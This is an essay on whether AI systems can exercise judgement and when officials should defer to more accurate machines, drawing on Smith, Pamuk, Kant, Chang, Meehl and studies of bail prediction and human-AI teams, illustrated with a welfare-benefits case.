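Brian Cantwell Smith developed the stronger sense in his book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The abstract of his talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, from the same year, defines judgement as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" that suits the situation. In her tribute to Smith, *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that by "dispassionate" he means fair and open-minded, not indifferent. Smith distinguishes judgement from reckoning, which is calculation over representations by a system that does not understand what they are about. He expected the effects of reckoning to rival those of the Scientific Revolution.

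He sets several conditions for judgement:

- The system must be directed towards the world, and not just towards its own representations.
- It must be able to tell things from representations of them, and let the world prevail when the two conflict.
- Something must be at stake for it.
- It must grasp the difference between what is actual, what is merely possible and what is impossible.

To exercise judgement, a system must recognise the difference between its records and the facts, and care about it. For example, an official with judgement knows that a claimant's file may not match her actual circumstances. If the file places her at an appointment and in hospital at the same time, he sees that one entry must be false and calls to find out which.

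Smith illustrates the second condition with a computer told to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for his own. Smith objects that the computer cannot distinguish the original stick from whatever fits the description "what is in the drive". He does not blame it for missing the swap, since there may have been nothing for it to detect. Similarly, if a clerk scans another woman's letter into the claimant's file, a scoring system will process the letter as the claimant's, because it treats "the claimant" as whoever the file describes.

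Language models are a harder case. A model can explain the trick with the USB stick, and it might flag a letter whose dates do not fit the rest of the file. Mitchell thinks Smith's criticism still applies, because people had already divided the world into objects and written about them before any model learned from their texts. That is a fair account of where the model got its distinctions, but a law student gets most of hers from books too. Smith is vague about what having these distinctions requires, so it is unclear whether the model now has them. In the blog post *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), drossbucket complains that it is hard to tell when Smith is sketching a specific mechanism and when he is leaving a gap for some future theory. An engineer trying to build a system with judgement could not tell from the book whether she had succeeded.

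The condition about stakes makes sense only if it means that the official cares what happens to the claimant, not that he shares her fate. Smith took from the philosopher John Haugeland the remark that computers "don't give a damn". Schrier, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* (2021), suggests that they may lack a body to suffer the consequences. But the official does not suffer the consequences either, since he will get his salary whatever happens to the claimant. If he did have something to gain, such as a bonus for every payment he stopped, his colleagues would trust his judgement less. Smith did not think that only living things could meet the condition. As Schrier notes, he allowed that a genuinely intelligent machine was possible in principle, but he saw no approach to AI that had begun to work on the problem.

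### Two fears about relying on reckoning

Smith wrote that he was terrified that people might rely on reckoning systems where a situation calls for judgement, and that they might be so impressed by reckoning that they come to expect only that of one another.

To guard against the first danger, Smith advised using such systems only where people are prepared to take responsibility for every category, inference and piece of data involved. Taken literally, this would forbid even asking a language model for a summary, because nobody can inspect the billions of calculations behind one. Smith also didn't expect explanations to solve the problem. Elliott Hauser, in a review that shares the book's title, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, describes Smith's view that an explanation in ordinary terms reduces a network's fine-grained detail to a few concepts, and that this reduction itself causes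 much harm. A label such as "good cause: no" would be an example. In practice, Smith advised keeping human judgement in the process.

Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum (2021), in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, apply the second fear to organisations. They take their idea of judgement from the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that people work out which values matter in the course of dealing with a situation, and do not bring a finished standard to it. Reckoning, by contrast, needs its values in advance, as a kind of data. Moser and colleagues think the damage comes about in roughly this way:

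1. Norms guide decisions, but decisions also shape norms, because people keep the ways of settling conflicts that have seemed to work.
2. To make an AI system behave ethically, its designers have to state values beforehand in a form that a program can process.
3. What does not fit that form drops out. Moser and colleagues call this *ontological assimilation*, meaning that people cut judgement down until it is reckoning.
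4. As organisations rely on the results, people come to regard what the system can process as all there is to consider.

They therefore distrust efforts to build "responsible AI", which they think may hasten the outcome those efforts are meant to prevent. In the benefits case, officials might begin by treating the system's output as evidence of good cause and end up using "good cause" to mean whatever the system approves. This could happen even if the system made no mistakes. Den Hond and Moser argue in a later chapter, *Morality and Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, that output without error or bias may still change human morality.

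The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. Moser and colleagues mention people who come to think of their health as the numbers on a fitness watch, and children who picked up a commanding tone from talking to voice assistants that their parents found rude. These examples show that people adapt to devices, but a child who orders a voice assistant around may still know how to speak politely to people. Their claim that reckoning needs predefined rules or labels also fits a scoring system better than a language model, which can process an excuse that nobody listed in advance.

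They cite a more serious example, the Dutch child-benefit affair, in which the authorities wrongly pursued families for fraud and the government resigned in 2021. But officials had also been enforcing a harsh repayment rule, and the courts allowed it for years. People can evidently reduce a benefits decision to a formula with little help from software.

### Pamuk's objections to the standard

In a review essay on Smith's book, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk similarly argues that technical calculation was displacing judgement in politics long before today's AI existed, so the technology cannot be the whole explanation. Smith could accept this and still fear that AI will speed the process up. In her other, more fundamental objections, Pamuk questions whether his ideal gives any guidance on when to use a machine.

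One difficulty is that people often fall short of this kind of judgement. Smith admits this and describes judgement as a standard to which human thinking should aspire. But Pamuk asks how often people judge well, what happens when they do not, and whether the results are worse than when a machine decides. Smith's own answer is that people who complain about the state of public debate show that they still remember the standard. Pamuk finds this hardly reassuring.

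A better answer is that the capacity to care matters after a failure. An official who closed the file at "no illness, no relatives" can hear about the neighbour the next day, feel ashamed, and reopen the case, perhaps along with others he closed that week. Whether officials do this is an empirical question, and they are unlikely to when each has forty files. Developers can also correct an AI system, and the correction then applies to every later file.

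Pamuk also points out that other ethical theories do not ask for judgement in Smith's sense. A utilitarian thinks the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, and that it can be found by calculation. A machine would need data for this but no sense of the world as real. It might even do better than people, who are biased partly because they are involved in the world. Hobbes would not have objected, and some followers of John Rawls might not either. Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off, and an algorithm could perhaps work out which policy does that.

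Smith could reply that a calculation is only as good as its data about people's lives. If the office measures hardship by counting complaints, claimants who are too ashamed to complain will look content, and somebody has to care about them enough to notice. This is a good reason to have people who care somewhere in the institution, but not to have one of them decide every case, because an auditor who reviewed the data each year might notice the same thing.

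Her most direct challenge is that the choice between a person and a machine may turn on how likely each is to err and how much the errors cost. When she wrote, AI systems did not seem to be wilfully cruel or self-interested, so removing the human being might sometimes be an improvement even for decisions that appear to need judgement. An office could apply the same idea to a single case. Let q be the probability that the claimant had good cause, S the harm of wrongly stopping a payment and C the harm of wrongly continuing one. Stopping has the lower expected harm if

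q × S < (1 − q) × C, which is the same as q < C / (S + C)

If a wrongful stop is nine times as bad as a wrongful payment, the office should stop payment only when q is below 0.1. But the office can't get that ratio from its records. Someone has to weigh what losing a month's rent does to a person against a small loss of public money, and Smith can fairly say that this takes judgement. Pamuk partly anticipates this point when she wonders whether her urge to weigh costs shows that she has already fallen into algorithmic thinking. As with the utilitarian's data, however, the judgement belongs to whoever sets the ratio, and a machine could then apply that ratio.

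Smith also replies that error rates are measured on the kinds of case that have already come up, whereas someone who cares is more likely to stop at a case that seems wrong. The office could test this prediction by adding invented files with strange excuses to the pile and comparing how often the officials and the system query them.

Pamuk also suspects that people redefine intelligence to exclude whatever machines become able to do. They once took feats of mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, but dismissed calculation as mindless once machines could do it. Smith can fairly reply that he was already asking what it takes to treat an object as an object in *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), long before deep learning succeeded, and that he likens judgement to an older idea, Aristotle's practical wisdom.

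He has no such defence against Pamuk's complaint that he never says how to tell tasks that need judgement from those that need only reckoning. She finds a possible criterion in the work of the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, which is that political decisions need judgement and purely technical ones do not. Counting missed appointments would be technical, but deciding whether the state should treat care for a neighbour like care for a relative would be political, even though the question comes up in one woman's file. That seems the right way to divide this case, but it will not confine judgement to a few decisions, because Coeckelbergh finds politics in almost every use of AI.

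### Acting for the right reasons

Pamuk's challenge about errors would have no force against an argument that never mentioned them. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, offer one about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. They also argue that nobody can turn moral judgement into rules, so that a rule-following machine will make moral mistakes, but that argument loses much of its force once systems learn from examples. The other is meant to hold even if the machine decides as well as a human soldier:

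1. To act for a reason, one needs certain attitudes. Some philosophers say these are a belief and a desire, and others say that one must take some consideration to count in favour of the act.
2. A machine has no such attitudes.
3. So a machine cannot act for the right reasons, even when it does exactly what a good soldier would do.
4. There is a serious moral objection to letting something that cannot act for the right reasons decide who lives and who dies.

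Purves and colleagues support the last step with two imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who joins a just war because he longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group, although he shoots only legitimate targets. The other is a sociopath who obeys the laws of war but feels nothing about the people he kills. Most of us would not want an army to send either. Purves and colleagues accept that a few sociopaths will always get through recruitment, but think that a policy of deploying them in large numbers would be much worse, and that deploying autonomous weapons resembles such a policy. They think the objection always counts against the weapons, but they do not call for an absolute ban, because other considerations could outweigh it, for example if machines made far fewer moral or practical mistakes.

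*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers are not ideal ones. They will probably act for the right reasons but may not, so the paper argues that it is better to send a machine that cannot act for the wrong ones. This reply works well against the example of the racist, who repels us because of a hatred the machine lacks, but less well against the example of the sociopath, who has no hatred either.

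*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* likewise requires only that a machine do better than the average soldier, and cites a US Army study from the Iraq War that found "staggering" numbers of war crimes that soldiers admitted to or had seen. But the study is evidence about conduct, and Purves and colleagues had already granted that good enough conduct could outweigh their objection. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, goes further and maintains that the argument is unsound.

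The claim that machines lack the relevant attitudes can also be challenged. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that because military robots will make mistakes, engineers should want them to interpret human blame correctly and respond to it. A robot that changed its conduct when someone blamed it would, in one sense, respond to reasons. But the first step of the argument seems to require that the robot also regard the blame as deserved, and it might not.

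Even if machines lack these attitudes, it is unclear why that should matter so much. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, a later paper by Purves and Jenkins with Michael Skerker, acknowledges that critics have struggled to explain why it should make a significant moral difference whether a machine or a human kills a combatant.

### Three officials who reach the same verdict

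The argument is easier to assess in a case that involves no deaths, such as the benefits case. Suppose three officials each decide it, and all of them rightly continue the payment.

The first cares about the claimant. He pictures her at the bedside, thinks nobody decent would have left, and is glad the rule lets him pay her. The second is indifferent to claimants but has seen hundreds of files. He recognises that somebody was in serious need and had no one else, and approves the payment. The third follows a flowchart drawn up by a thoughtful colleague: "Was someone dying? Was the claimant the only person available? If so, continue payment."

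Only the first official clearly acts for the reasons that make the decision right. If that were enough to make the other two decisions wrong, the claimant should have some complaint about them, but it is hard to say what. She gets the same money on the same day. She might think less of the second official if she knew he had been thinking about lunch, but she could hardly ask the office to decide her case again for that reason. The first official deserves more credit, but this does not change what the office owes her. Perhaps killing is so grave that a killer's reasons matter to the victim in a way that an official's reasons do not matter to a claimant. If so, the argument about weapons does not apply to welfare offices.

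The official with the flowchart is the most like a machine. His own reason for using the chart is that the office told him to, but it was his colleague who thought about dying people and those who sit with them. If her reasons can govern the decision through him, they could presumably also govern it through a conventional program that contained the same questions. With a trained network, whose conditions nobody wrote, the office may be unable to identify anyone whose reasons governed the decision.

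The three officials start to differ on the next file, from a claimant who missed his appointments because a friend was threatening suicide and he was afraid to leave him alone. Under the flowchart, this does not count as someone dying, so the third official stops the payment. The first rings the claimant to find out more. The second may also recognise the case, but if he is unsure, he has less motive to ring.

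Caring can therefore help an official get cases right by making him look further. This may be relevant to Guiomar and colleagues' finding that models were worse than people at choosing what evidence to gather, although nothing in their four-button game suggests that indifference was the cause. Caring can also lead an official astray, since he may do more for a claimant who writes movingly than for one who reports the same facts curtly, whereas the flowchart treats them alike.

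In the argument so far, caring matters only because it affects accuracy, so a system that was accurate without caring would be no worse. The comparison with a policy of deploying sociopaths is harder to dismiss. A claimant might forgive one indifferent official but still object to an office that deliberately hired only indifferent people, because of what that policy implied about the office's attitude towards her.

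### Schönecker on moral feeling

The philosopher Dieter Schönecker thinks that the indifference of machines follows from what they are. His chapter in *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (Kim and Schönecker, 2022) develops the argument, mentioned earlier, that practical reason cannot be artificial because computers do not feel. Many readers take Kant for a philosopher who had no use for feelings in ethics. Schönecker argues that he gave one of them an indispensable role:

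1. Human beings have desires that can conflict with morality, so they experience the moral law as a command.
2. Reason tells them *what* the law commands, through a test of whether everyone could act as they propose to.
3. They know *that* the command binds them through a feeling, which Kant calls respect. No chain of reasoning could prove it to them.
4. Computers have no feelings.
5. So a computer cannot understand that it ought to do anything.

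Schönecker grants that a computer might run the test in the second step and so act *according to* duty, by doing what duty requires, but he holds that it could not act *from* duty, that is, because duty requires it. He also refuses to rely on the claim that computers cannot judge because judgement goes beyond rules, since quick moral intuitions may rest on an unconscious weighing of goods that could itself follow rules.

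The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which Schönecker defends with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she apparently learns what it is like to see red. So physical facts seem to leave out experience. Schönecker adds that we can know everything about how a computer works, and that there is nothing it is like to be one.

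This addition does not follow from the story about Mary, which if anything counts against it. If complete physical knowledge leaves out experience, then we cannot use complete physical knowledge of a computer to show that it has none. Schönecker concedes that if minds evolved from matter, they might also arise in computers. He thinks this very unlikely, because a computer is primitive compared with even a single living cell, and he sees no more reason to attribute a mind to a computer than to a sewing machine. He may be right, but this is a judgement about how likely present machines are to have minds, not an argument about what a machine could be.

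Schönecker mentions a second difficulty, which concerns God. In Kant's view, a holy being has no desires that could conflict with morality, so it does not experience morality as a command and needs no feeling of respect for it, yet its will is perfectly good. It seems, then, that a being can be moral without moral feeling. Schönecker answers that a holy being at least wills something, while a computer wills nothing because its states are not really about anything. His argument then depends on whether computers understand rather than whether they feel, and that is an old dispute that Searle's Chinese room did not settle.

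Even if the argument succeeds, Kant would not conclude that the indifferent official in the benefits case had wronged the claimant. He would deny the decision moral worth, because the official acts according to duty but not from duty. But he held that legal duties concern what people do and not why they do it, so an office that owes the claimant money fulfils its duty by paying her. Moral feeling would matter more to a decision that the law leaves open, such as whether to visit her and ask how she is coping.

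### Choices with no best option

In all these examples, someone is trying to find the right answer. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some choices have no right answer, and that a person then has to commit to an option instead of calculating. In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) uses her work to decide which choices people should not hand over to AI. He argues that this cannot depend on the stakes, because people already let software trade shares and drive cars. It cannot depend on whether a choice is personal either, because if there were a correct answer about someone's ideal job, it would be absurd to ignore it just because the question was personal.

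His example is a choice between becoming a musician and becoming an accountant, where all that matters is artistic pleasure and financial security. Suppose that after careful thought neither job seems better. They might be equally good, but a small change shows that they are not:

1. Suppose the two jobs are exactly equal in value.
2. Add $500 a year to the accountant's salary. The improved job is better than the original one.
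3. Anything better than one of two equal options is also better than the other, so the improved job must be better than being a musician.
4. But it need not be. Someone torn between music and accountancy is usually still torn after an offer of $500.
5. So the original jobs were not equal.

Chang calls such options *on a par*. The reasons for each don't settle the choice, so the person must decide what to stand for, and this commitment gives her a new reason to choose one of them. Kozlovski compares her to an author writing the next line of her life, not a detective looking for a solution. A programmer could easily make a system output "accountant", but a person who obeyed it would give up the chance to shape who she is. Making the system more accurate would not remove this objection, because the choice has no correct answer.

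Someone could dispute the fourth step. One job may be better even though the person cannot tell which, and $500 may be too little to overcome her uncertainty. A system with detailed information about her might then be able to identify the better job. The philosopher John Broome has proposed a different explanation, that "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is, with no sharp point at which one job becomes better than the other. On that view, there may be neither a hidden fact for a system to discover nor a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

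Even if Chang is right, a person can let a chatbot choose her career without giving up the commitment. She could feel disappointed when it picks "accountant" and realise that she wants to be a musician, or she could accept the pick and then commit herself to the job. Kozlovski's objection applies mainly to people who never make the choice their own, and some of them would have drifted into a career without a chatbot.

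This kind of commitment belongs to the person whose life the choice will shape, which limits what the argument can show about the welfare office. If compassion for those who care for neighbours and fairness to those who kept their appointments are on a par, it would be alarming for each official to choose between them by deciding what sort of person he wanted to be, because a claimant's income would then depend on which official handled her file. Kozlovski allows that companies and societies face hard choices too, so the legislature or the office could publicly commit itself to one reading of "good cause". A machine might then apply that reading to many of the files.

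The claimant also had a choice to make each morning she stayed at her neighbour's bedside. A chatbot could have told her when the nurse was due and what would happen if she missed a third appointment. If Chang is right, it might still have been unable to tell her whether to go to the appointment, because that depended partly on how much she was prepared to lose for her neighbour.

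## When it is rational to defer to a more accurate machine

The question of whether a prisoner will commit another crime after release has a right answer, though the question of whether to become a musician or an accountant may not. An official has an obvious reason to adopt the answers of a machine that gets factual questions like this right more often than he does, because he will make fewer mistakes. That reason holds even if the machine understands nothing and has no interest in the outcome.

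### Meehl's comparison of experts and formulas

The American psychologist Paul Meehl argued for using formulas to make predictions in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) explains that Meehl compared two ways of using the same information about a person to predict one of a few possible outcomes. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the information in their head, while in statistical prediction, a fixed rule combines it according to what happened in past cases.

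The earliest study that Meehl found dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess used the records of 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois parole board to score each man on 21 factors, such as whether he had ever held a job, with one point for each favourable factor. He predicted that anyone with at least ten points would keep to his parole. Two prison psychiatrists also judged the men, but they could answer "uncertain".

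| | Right about men expected to keep parole | Right about men expected to break it |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

Burgess's points did at least as well as either psychiatrist on both measures, and they gave a verdict on every man.

Later studies mostly went the same way. In their 2000 meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. These methods substantially outperformed experts in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Recht reports that experts were substantially better in fewer than 6%, so formulas usually did about as well as experts or better. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout mention a formula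 that beat expert tasters at predicting the auction prices of mature red Bordeaux, and quote a description of the wine trade's reaction as "somewhere between violent and hysterical".

Recht argues that the formula's advantage follows almost automatically from the way these studies keep score. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records, and 30 of them go on to break parole. A forecaster gives each man a probability p of breaking it. His score for that man is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the man breaks parole and 0 if he does not, so a lower score is better. If he gives everyone the same p, his average score is

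0.3(p − 1)² + 0.7p²

If 30% of men with the same record have the outcome being forecast, the average squared error is lowest, at 0.21, when every man gets a 30% forecast. A psychiatrist who gives half the men 50% and the other half 10%, on hunches that turn out to be worthless, has an average squared error of 0.25. Other ways of scoring lead to the same conclusion. Among people with the same record, the best forecast depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group, which can be found by counting past cases.

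The argument assumes that the psychiatrist knows nothing relevant beyond the record, but Meehl saw that experts sometimes know more. In his example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema this Friday, as he does on 90% of Fridays, but the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. Similarly, in the benefits case, a scoring system that has no column for neighbours can't take the dying neighbour into account.

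Meehl answered that the exceptions should be scored too. If an official overrules the formula whenever a case seems different to him, someone can count how often he is right, so "always the actuary will have the final word". Recht objects that people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average. A claimant who knows her excuse is unusual could reasonably prefer an official who would notice it, even if the formula does better on most files. But the office has to choose a method for everyone, and it can hardly exempt its officials from Meehl's count just because they feel sure.

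Formulas also go out of date as people and circumstances change. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they stop working well within a few years. An office that defers to a system because of its record needs to know how recent that record is.

### Bail decisions and the missing outcomes

The best-known modern comparison concerns bail. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to jail the defendant until trial, based on a prediction of what he would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning system on past cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. In one simulation, the system could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more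 crime.

Nobody can get such figures just by counting, because the records do not show what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it as a graduate student advising a company that made small loans. When a loan officer approved a loan that the system predicted would default, the repayment data showed which of them was right. When the officer refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no repayment data.

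Kleinberg and colleagues relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Their method starts with the people a lenient judge released, whose later behaviour is on record, and has the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until the total jailed matches a strict judge's. It then compares crime among the rest with crime among the people the strict judge released, which doesn't require guessing how anyone in jail would have behaved. But a simulation that releases people the judges jailed has to estimate this, and the estimate will be too optimistic if the judges saw danger signs that never reached the records, such as a threat made in court.

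Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, work out how uncertain the missing outcomes make the comparison between judge and algorithm. Suppose both kinds of mistake count equally and, out of 1,000 defendants, a judge jails 50 whom an algorithm would release. If all 50 would have committed crimes if released, the algorithm makes 50 more mistakes than the judge. If none would have, it makes 50 fewer. Without further evidence, the difference could lie anywhere between these two figures, a range of 100 mistakes.

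They also ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of 1,891 hearings, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation based mainly on a score called the Public Safety Assessment, which uses the defendant's age and criminal history. The judge chose between cash bail and release without a deposit. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with it from about 70% to 75%, but did not make the decisions more accurate. The recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge, largely because they would have required cash bail from too many people who would not have offended. A language model from 2024 or earlier also did worse than the judge, but its result is weak evidence about current models.

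The simulation and the trial tested different machines, which may explain why their results seem to point in opposite directions. Kleinberg and colleagues built their own system, while the Public Safety Assessment is a simple points score, closer to Burgess's than to modern machine learning. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on such tools and find that comparisons with human predictions are mixed and that the tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. They cite a review of six pretrial tools, whose scores for telling defendants apart ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. A tool with a score of 0.7 would rank a defendant who offends above one who does not about 70% of the time, and guessing would score 0.5. Tools with these scores give judges useful information, but they are hardly accurate enough to make a judge's own view irrelevant.

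For language models, most of the evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, it did significantly better than people alone on decision tasks, where the answer is a choice between set options. On tasks that involved creating something, the two did about equally well. Meehl's finding therefore seems to extend to generative AI, at least where researchers can score the answers.

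### Pre-emption

An official who consults a more accurate machine could either adopt its verdict outright or weigh it with his own reasons. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority's directive *pre-empts* the reasons people already had, meaning that it replaces those reasons instead of being added to them. Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator expect him to consider their arguments. If they then weighed his ruling against those same arguments, they would count the arguments twice and might as well not have asked him. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief. On her view, a patient whose doctor is much more likely to be right should replace his own diagnosis with the doctor's.

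Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether users should treat AI systems in the same way. He thinks some systems could count as "artificial epistemic authorities", because they are in a much better position than the user to find the truth about some subject and can help the user find it. They need not have beliefs. The case for pre-emption rests on their track record:

1. The system gets questions of this kind right more often than the user does.
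2. If the user always adopts its answer, he will be right as often as it is.
3. If he weighs its answer against his own reasons, he will sometimes reject it, and when he does he will usually be wrong.
4. So he does best to replace his own reasons with its answer.

Lange argues that three familiar objections to pre-emption become more serious when the authority is an AI system. First, an authority may have missed a reason that the user knows about, and a system's general success can lead users to assume that it has taken everything into account. The official might assume that the system had considered the neighbour when it had no information about her. Second, pre-emption can keep people trusting the wrong authorities, because it requires them to set aside the doubts that might change their minds. Lange thinks this is worse with AI because a system can shape what its users read and does not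 hesitate as an unsure expert would. Third, a doctor who sets aside her own reasons and defers to an unexplained output is left with a diagnosis she has no grounds for.

Language models weaken the last two objections a little, since they write out reasons and often express doubts. But the reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer, and in Scalena and colleagues' tests, apparent second thoughts rarely changed the answer. Language models don't weaken the objection about missed reasons, which is the same problem as Meehl's broken leg.

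Lange's alternative is a *total evidence* view, on which the system's output is a weighty reason that the user adds to his own. He turns it into a rule. The user should defer to a system with a proven record unless one of four things is true:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
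- A person or system of comparable reliability disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

He accepts that few current systems would easily meet the standard for an epistemic authority. The rule is sensible, but it is closer to pre-emption than its name suggests, because if none of the four exceptions applies, the user defers and his own reasons make no difference. Zagzebski could probably accept most of it, since nobody thinks a patient should defer to his doctor on matters outside medicine. They would still disagree about how freely a user may appeal to reasons that the system did not take into account, because almost any official who disagrees with a machine's output could claim to have some.

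### What disagreement with the machine shows

A numerical example makes it easier to see when an official should act on his own reasons. Suppose every case has two possible answers. The machine is right in 90% of cases and the officer in 80%, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

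- The machine is right and the officer wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases.
- The officer is right and the machine wrong in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of cases.

The officer and the machine disagree in 26% of cases, and the machine is right in 18/26, or about 69%, of those. An officer who knows only this should go with the machine even when he is sure of his own answer.

However, he should be less confident in the result. Officer and machine are both right in 72% of cases and both wrong in 2%, so when they agree, their answer is right about 97% of the time. An officer who discards his own view cannot tell these cases from the ones where they disagree, in which the machine is right 69% of the time. If a colleague can review a quarter of the office's files, the office should pick those on which officer and machine disagree. The total evidence view is therefore a better guide to how confident to be, even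 where pre-emption leads to the right choice of answer.

These figures assume that the officer and the machine make errors independently. If both learned from past decisions that treated the rule's two examples as a complete list, they may both overlook the neighbour, and their agreement will be very weak evidence that they are right. Their agreement is equally weak evidence if the officer sees the machine's answer first and accepts it without checking, a tendency known as automation bias.

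So far, the officer has not known which cases the machine gets wrong. Now suppose that one case in ten is unusual and that the machine is right in only half of those. To be right in 90% of cases overall, it must be right in about 94% of the ordinary ones. The officer is right in 80% of both kinds, and he may decide a tenth of the cases himself.

| Files the officer takes over | Overall accuracy |
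|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| A tenth, picked at random | 89% |
| A tenth, of which half are unusual | 91% |
| Exactly the unusual tenth | 93% |

In the best case, the machine correctly decides ordinary files amounting to 85% of the total and the officer correctly decides unusual files amounting to another 8%, so 93% of all decisions are correct. In the random case, the machine keeps nine-tenths of the files and gets 90% of them right, while the officer gets 80% of the rest right, so the total is 81% + 8% = 89%.

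The officer breaks even when about a third of the files he takes over are actually unusual. Random picking would give him one unusual file in ten, so he has to do more than three times as well as that. Step 3 of the argument for pre-emption is true only of an officer who cannot do this. He also has to be better than the machine at the unusual files, because finding them would gain the office nothing if he too got only half of them right.

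### Whether people and AI do better together

Many offices keep a person in charge of an AI system in the hope that the two together will do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average results divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger on tasks that required choosing between set options (g = −0.27).

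The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, which used the same kind of participants and the same AI accuracy for both:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
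|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If the errors were independent, at least one of the two was right about roughly 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews, so someone who always knew which to trust would have reached those figures. The participants came close with the birds, but with the reviews they would have done better to follow the AI every time. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If that is right, officials will be worst at spotting the machine's mistakes where it outperforms them, which is also where an office is most likely to use it. The hypothesis may not hold for an official who is worse than the machine on ordinary files but has seen many unusual ones.

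Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, which covers only generative AI and almost entirely different experiments, found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), though the second figure comes from only 54 experiments. Results varied greatly between experiments, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular office. Combinations tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the better results. A welfare office might therefore have an official telephone the claimant while the system checks the appointment records, instead of having both judge the same file.

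AI agents produced the 2026 figures by searching for papers, deciding which ones to include and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and had a different AI model check others. Anyone who accepts the figures is trusting a machine's reading of 420 papers. A good reason to trust it is that the result matches what the researchers found in 2024 without such a system.

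### Accuracy without an outcome

Later events show whether a prediction about a defendant released on bail was right, but not whether the claimant had good cause. So if a supplier says its system is right about good cause in 90% of cases, the office has to ask what the supplier compared the outputs with.

Officials' past decisions may be wrong. Appeals are a better comparison because a tribunal has looked at the case again. But a tribunal hears only from people who appealed a refusal, so the selective labels problem recurs. The office could also ask a panel of experienced officials to decide a sample of files without seeing the system's output. This is probably the best of these options, though the result can depend on how the office words the question.

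Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, show how much the wording can matter. They invented four simple codes, for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code came with 2,000 pictures or short texts, and 20 people judged each item in each of two main conditions. In one condition, people said only whether the item had certain features, such as a large dog, and the researchers then applied the code. In the other, people read the code and said whether the item broke it.

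People found fewer violations of the same code when they judged violations directly than their answers about features implied. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Models trained on the answers about features also found more violations than people who applied the code themselves. Telling people what the features were for did not remove the difference.

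An office could make the same mistake with its panel. Suppose it asks "Was the claimant ill?" and "Was she caring for a relative?" and then applies the rule to the answers. The key will record that she had no good cause, even though the panel may well say yes when asked "Did she have good cause?" The same system could score 90% against one key and much less against the other. The office should ask the direct question, because that is the one its officials have to answer.

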